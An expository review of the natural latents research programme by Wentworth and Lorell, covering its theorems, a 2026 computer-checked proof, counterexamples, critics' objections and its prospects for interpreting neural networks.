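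Their plan for a general proof began with two deterministic latents that are always available. A constant has total error I(X₁; X₂), and a copy of X₁ has total error H(X₁ | X₂). If no stochastic latent could do much better than these, the conjecture would follow. A reader gave a counterexample to that premise, in which two strings agree on their first k bits and each then contains k independent random bits. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, but the constant and the copies each have a total error of k bits.

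Harwood and Gillen suggested that an automated theorem prover might crack the problem in the next year or two. It took seven months.

### The computer-checked proof

In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, verified by the proof assistant Lean, that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The proof took about a month of work with large language models. Other contributors, also working with AI models, soon reduced the constant to 96, and one of them proved a version for any number of variables, with a bound that depends on that number. The best possible constant for two variables is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects it to lie between about 2 and 5.

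So the conjecture is true, but a constant of 96 is too large to help in ordinary cases. The constant latent already has a total error of I(X₁; X₂), and the theorem improves on that only if some stochastic latent has a total error below 1/96 of the shared information. For two batches of 1,000 flips, the bias has a total error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. The batches share only 3.9 bits, so the constant latent already does better than that. A constant of 2 would lower the guarantee to about 2 bits, which would improve on the constant latent.

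The theorem also bounds only the sum of the errors. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a noisy copy of it. A stochastic latent that reveals X₁ one time in ten and is blank otherwise lowers the mediation error by a tenth, and adds a tenth of the redundancy error that a full copy of X₁ would add. A deterministic latent either leaves the mediation error unchanged or adds at least as much redundancy error as the full copy. One therefore cannot hold the mediation error fixed and bound the increase in redundancy error alone.

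The new bound does not solve the May 2025 problem, because a redundant variable need not mediate and the bound is useless when the mediation error is large. A reader asked about progress on the problem after the August 2026 proof appeared, and nobody in the discussion reported any.

### What the 2025 paper proves

In September 2025, a few weeks before the flaw came to light, Wentworth and Lorell rewrote their main exposition around deterministic latents. They considered their earlier paper, which used stochastic latents, mediocre because it had an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout.

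Wentworth and Lorell (2025) again consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on P(X). If Λ mediates to within ε₁, and each of X₁ and X₂ determines Λ′ to within ε₂, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

This result is stronger than the 2023 theorem, which bounded only what Λ′ adds about the data, because here Λ nearly determines Λ′ itself. It doesn't need to assume that the latents are independent, since a variable that the data nearly determine can depend on little else. The paper also proves the converse in this stricter setting, that only natural latents guarantee translation.

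None of these results used the withdrawn proof, and they all still hold. The proof's failure did undermine a remark in the accompanying post, where Wentworth and Lorell said they could now use deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality". They later added a notice that the proof had a fatal flaw. The 2026 proof supports the remark in principle, but with a large loss of accuracy. This loss matters for the paper's own examples, the bias of a die and the temperature of a gas, which fit the definition only after rounding.

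### Two agents who almost agree

All these theorems assume that the agents make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows what can happen when their predictions differ.

Suppose a channel takes a message of a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, meaning that the output equals the input. She assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, in which case the output is random and unrelated to the input. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working.

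The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. If Alice is right, the output matches the input, and Bob gave each such pair about 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability that Alice did. If Bob is right, the output doesn't match, and Alice's probability is lower than Bob's by about the same factor. Fifty bits is about the size of six characters of stored text.

The message is a natural latent for Alice, while a constant is one for Bob, because he thinks there is nothing to share. The errors are tiny in both cases, since a million bits times 2⁻⁵⁰ is about a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits about the data and Bob's contains none. Lengthening the message and shrinking the mixed-in probability can make the latents as accurate as one likes and the gap between them exponentially larger than the divergence. This rules out any general bound on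 the difference between latents in terms of KL divergence.

A partial repair followed in July 2024. If each agent constructs a latent by resampling all n data variables under its own distribution, the agents roughly agree on what any given value of the latent would imply about the data, though their latents may still differ greatly in how much information they usually carry. The expected disagreement is at most (n + 1) · D(P‖Q), where P and Q are the agents' distributions, because resampling each variable can add at most D(P‖Q) to the divergence between them. For the channel, the bound is 150 bits and the actual disagreement is about 100. The bound would be very weak with thousands of variables, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre. They suggest working with a few variables at a time.

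In August 2024 they proved that a latent which is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions is also natural over each distribution in the mixture. The channel has a latent of this kind: the message if input and output match, and a blank if they don't. For Alice it is nearly always the message, and for Bob it is nearly always the blank. It satisfies the conditions almost perfectly for both. Even for someone who thinks the channel is equally likely to be working or broken, each redundancy error is only about 1 bit, compared with roughly 500,000 bits of shared information. So the agents have a concept they could share, but nothing in the original conditions makes either of them choose it.

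Several readers questioned whether the counterexample was a problem. One imagined a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between two rival theories of how to predict brain activity. The paper contains few bits, but neuroscientists who read it should change their concepts a great deal. Another reader thought that a realistic agent would keep both hypotheses about the channel, each with its own concepts, and weigh them against each other, which is close to what the shared latent does.

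The readers are right that a good theory should let a small amount of evidence change a mind's concepts. But the agenda's goal is to translate between a person and an AI that have learned from different data, and their predictions will differ by far more than 50 bits. One reader thought such differences were unlikely to resemble those between Alice and Bob. That may well be true, but guaranteeing translation would require a theorem specifying which differences are harmless, and KL divergence alone can't distinguish those from harmful ones.

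## Whether natural latents capture human concepts and help to read neural networks

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains how the theorem is supposed to help people read an AI's concepts. In its example, Alice models a long list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network whose internals are messy. The die's bias is approximately a natural latent over the first 100 numbers, X₁, and the next 100, X₂.

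Suppose a researcher finds activations in Bob's network (the values its units compute) that mediate between X₁ and X₂. By minimality, these activations must encode the bias, though they may also encode other information. If she instead finds activations that she can estimate from either batch alone, then by maximality the bias contains all the information they carry about the data. These activations may capture only part of the bias, such as how often a 1 or a 2 comes up. Activations that meet both conditions are approximately equivalent to the bias.

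The die example can be applied to alignment by replacing Alice with a person and the bias with a concept such as "tree". One can then match something inside the network to something outside it, provided that human concepts are roughly natural latents, that the AI and the person make the same predictions about some set of observables, and that both divide those observables into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell think most of the value of interpretability comes from this matching. Reducing a network to a simpler equivalent circuit is easier, but it doesn't show what the circuit represents.

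### Why words might refer to natural latents

The main argument that human concepts are natural latents comes from how people learn words. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images. A rule for recognising dogs must give an answer for each of them, and someone who considered every possible rule would need about that many labelled examples. Yet people usually grasp what "dog" means from one to five examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer that people find a small number of candidate categories by looking at the world, before anyone tells them the names. Two neighbours also mean the same thing by "dog" although they have seen different dogs, so either one's sample must be enough to reveal the category, which is the redundancy condition.

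The argument gives less support to mediation. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that a word refers to the most informative redundant variable, which is a natural latent if one exists. But people could learn words just as quickly if those words referred to less informative redundant variables, and the argument doesn't show that a natural latent exists.

Some everyday objects, such as a wooden chair, fit the definition well. The position and orientation of one piece of the chair show roughly where all the others are, and the pieces' small vibrations are more or less independent. Dogs are harder to fit, because a single dog may have three legs and so doesn't show that dogs normally have four. Wentworth and Lorell therefore take each part of the data to be a random set of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. Two such sets have nearly the same statistics, and these statistics are the natural latent. Nobody knows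 them all, since they include the genome that dogs have in common. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an open research question why people should organise their thinking around a variable whose value they mostly don't know.

### Subgroups and donuts

One reader objected that this makes the concept of a human far too large. Women resemble each other in ways that people in general do not, and so do children or members of one ethnic group. A latent that makes individual people independent must therefore contain the statistics of every such subgroup. The redundancy condition doesn't exclude these statistics, because they hardly change when one person is left out of the data. The objection is correct. The natural latent over people is closer to a statistical survey of humanity than to what people mean by "human", and a researcher who found it in a network would still have to separate the ordinary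 concept from the rest.

Adragna asked which natural latents an advanced AI would learn, since every subset of dogs has one. Three-legged grey dogs, for example, share everything that all dogs share plus a few further properties, and even 20 dogs have over a million subsets. Wentworth and Lorell answered a similar complaint by saying that latents spread over more of the world are more likely to matter. For example, the common features of cats are relevant wherever there are cats, while one cat's genome is relevant only near that cat. Their critic replied that the features all cats share need not be the ones that matter most about cats, especially to a mouse. If so, an agent's needs help determine which natural latents it uses, as Soares had expected in 2023.

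Rimon asked what happens when some parts of the data share more than others. Suppose three boxes of donuts have the same ratio of big to small donuts. Boxes 1 and 2 also have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, but box 3's flavours are unrelated to theirs. Each variable is a large sample from one box, and nobody knows the ratios in advance. The latent must include the flavour ratio of boxes 1 and 2, or their contents remain correlated. But box 3 gives no information about that ratio, so under strong redundancy there is no natural latent, even though all three boxes have the same size ratio. The 2023 definition does allow one, because either box 1 or box 2 reveals the flavour ratio if the other is dropped. That latent, however, combines a fact about three boxes with a fact about two, much as "human" absorbed the subgroups.

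A reader suggested splitting each donut into its size and its flavour, so that the sizes have a natural latent and the flavours don't. But the reader added that nearly everything in the world is slightly correlated with everything else, so an unrestricted search for such splits would find a common concept in any pile of things, even one of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. Rimon thought it made sense to say that the donut data were badly divided, and thought the research would have to solve this problem anyway.

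It is also unclear how much redundancy to require. A reader pointed out that no single atom of a dog reveals that it is a dog, and Wentworth and Lorell agreed that strong redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. They thought the weaker condition was wrong too, because a dog is still recognisable after far more than one atom is removed.

### Objects, categories and circular definitions

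A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) complained that the theory lumps together importantly different things, such as a particular rigid body, which is an object, and "tree", which is a category. Formal semantics separates the two at the most elementary level. The commenter compared Wentworth to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon accused of leaping from a few examples to the most general principles.

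The charge is only partly fair, because the theory can express the difference between an object and a category, even though that difference isn't part of the definition. For a chair, the parts of the data are pieces of the chair, and for dogs they are sets of dogs. Wentworth and Lorell also use two kinds of latent to describe a category. Whether an animal is a dog is a natural latent over that animal's features, because its genome, face or bark alone would be enough to tell. The general properties of dogs are a natural latent over many dogs. Wentworth and Lorell also concede in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* that everyday concepts are more complicated structures, each involving several natural latents. They hope to extend the theorem to these structures, but they have proved it only for the components.

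Defining "dog" by the statistics of sets of dogs looks circular. Wentworth and Lorell compare it to clustering, in which an algorithm solves two equations together:

membership = f(data, parameters)

parameters = g(data, membership).

The algorithm guesses the parameters of each cluster, assigns the animals to clusters, recalculates the parameters, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The parameters and assignments depend on each other, like the unknowns in a pair of equations. Such equations usually have a small number of solutions. For example, x = y + 1 and y = x/2 together give x = 2 and y = 1. The circularity would be a problem only if the second equation restated the first, as y = x − 1 does.

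A reader objected that this moves the choice from animals to features, since people know to examine fur and bark only because they already know about dogs. Wentworth and Lorell accept that choosing features is a separate problem. They expect most broad selections of features to produce the same clusters, which is plausible for dogs.

It is less plausible that natural latents capture the concepts that matter most to alignment. The critic who raised the point about objects and categories expects "love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" to depend on the architecture of the human mind, so an AI may have no natural use for them. Another reader observed that if "good" is a natural abstraction, then so is "seems good but is actually bad". A researcher who finds one of these two in a network still has to work out which it is.

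### Shared predictions and shared parts

A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* noted that AI systems learn from data that people can't learn much from. The reply was that the two agents need to agree only about X, so they can have learned from different sources and can disagree about the rest of the world.

They must agree very closely on X itself, as the million-bit channel showed, but some concepts survive larger changes in prediction than the theorem allows. One reader's example was that people want to say "water" is the same concept before and after the discovery that it is H₂O, even though the discovery changed their predictions about it.

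The mathematics also leaves open how the agents should divide X into parts. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree or converge on a division, and they usually picture the parts as separated in time or space. Wentworth had appealed to the locality of physics, and one participant in the donut discussion added that an agent's sensors and actuators are also in particular places. On this view, the natural parts are small regions of space and time, and the main remaining choice is how coarse to make them.

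This works well for a gas, where almost any two chunks far enough apart give the same latent. It doesn't help with the donuts, since a donut's size and flavour are in the same place. It doesn't help much with dogs either, because one has to recognise dogs before sorting them into sets.

### What a mediator in a network would reveal

Even if all its premises hold, the theorem may reveal little about a network. Since X₁ alone is a mediator, a layer that stores the first 100 numbers passes the mediation test. A researcher can calculate the die's bias from that layer, just as from the numbers themselves. To learn how the network represents the bias, the researcher needs activations that also satisfy redundancy, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any exist.

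A reviewer of the 2023 post suggested that an AI with plenty of computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete catalogue of types of tree. The catalogue contains the same information, so the theorem still holds, but the AI may not store "tree" in any easily accessible form. The reviewer thought this was harmless for communication between agents but more of a problem for interpretability, which may have to include some inference by the network itself.

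### The image editor and the fluid simulator

Wentworth and Lorell tried to apply the theory almost at once, spending three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor based on a standard image-generating network. A user would change natural latents inside the network, which Wentworth and Lorell hoped would match human concepts better than the variables in earlier editors of this kind. They called the project a "speedrun" of the theory-practice gap because they tried the easiest and crudest method at every step. They didn't really expect this to succeed, but they thought a failure would at least teach them something.

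The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth and Lorell learned little from it. They came to regard the project as "a pretty major mistake". The editor's failure is weak evidence against the theory, since a crude implementation can fail for many reasons. It also makes the earlier success with an image generator look less impressive. Wentworth explained that the earlier experiment, which used a small network trained on handwritten digits, had worked about as well as the editor. In 2022 he was satisfied if an edit moved anything in a natural way, but the editor was supposed to make changes like moving one person's head.

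They also spent several weeks of 2024 on fluid mechanics. To simulate a fluid at several scales, a person usually has to decide which summary statistics matter at each scale and program them by hand. Natural latents would ideally supply the statistics automatically, and Wentworth thought that a simulator built this way could make all existing ones obsolete. By the end of the year the project had produced nothing notable. He and Lorell had by then started another project with an image generator, but he doesn't mention that project in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. The 2026 contributions by Harwood, Gillen and others concerned the mathematics, not trained networks.

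Wentworth prefers image generators to language models because he wants to know which patterns in the physical world a network learns. Text already consists of human symbols, and a statistical relation between the words "human" and "dog" is weak evidence about actual humans and dogs. He called the field's focus on language models a mistake. Several readers disagreed. One thought pixels were much messier than text, because an image shows a three-dimensional scene from one angle, while text comes sorted into concepts. Wentworth answered that this sorting is one of the main things interpretability has to explain.

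He has a point about what needs explaining, but language models are the systems people most need to read. A critic of his work noted that other researchers had already identified concepts such as "Arabic" and "truth-telling" in real language models. Research on natural latents has not produced a comparable result.

### Votes, footholds and critics

At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that natural latents had "basically solved" the problem of approximation, the biggest weakness of his earlier mathematics, though this holds only for agents who make identical predictions. He was less optimistic about the plan as a whole. He had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared framework and speed up, and he now put the probability of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to become three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track.

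LessWrong's users vote every year on which older posts have held up best. In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, *Natural Latents: The Math* is seventeenth, three places below the critical review by Chan, Lang and Jenner. This shows that readers valued the post, but not that its theory describes real minds. The reviewer who worried about the catalogue of trees called the post a classic and praised it for attacking an important problem directly, with a new method of proof and an actual technical result. The same reviewer listed as weaknesses its need for nearly identical observations and beliefs, its vagueness about how to separate the variables in a stream of data, and Wentworth and Lorell's difficulty in building anything useful with it. Another reviewer gave it 4 points instead of 9 because they had found the idea helpful mainly for noticing when a conversation mixes high-level and low-level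 questions.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls natural latents "a major foothold" and suggests that they may be the only rigorous one so far on the core problem. He says that he and Lorell now focus mainly on finding the next foothold. Two commenters on the update were unimpressed. One thought that the work clarified some toy cases, but guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts. This commenter compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, and admitted to offering few arguments for this view. The other, who had complained about objects and categories, strongly disagreed with the figure if it meant 10,000 contributions on the level of Wentworth's, but did not think natural latents were much progress either.

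Wentworth lists several gaps in the theory. Natural latents identify which information matters over long distances, but are much less informative about how to represent it. For a gas, temperature and pressure contain the same information as pressure and density, and the theory gives no reason to choose one pair over the other. It may identify the variables that appear in a law without giving the law. It also doesn't explain how to generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary. Filling in a small patch of a system first requires a realistic boundary for the patch, which Wentworth doesn't know how to produce. He also wants to know why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with boxes joined by lines. One reader suggested that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once, so nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C.

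All of these gaps concern patterns in the world. Wentworth understands even less about how a network comes to represent such patterns, which the "grand theorem" would have to explain. He thinks natural latents might help, and that something like singular learning theory is probably necessary. That theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its errors. A reader replied that the standard version describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network at once. Real training moves in small steps from its current setting, so it can miss a good solution that it can't reach piece by piece. Wentworth says that none of these tools directly addresses the core of the problem.
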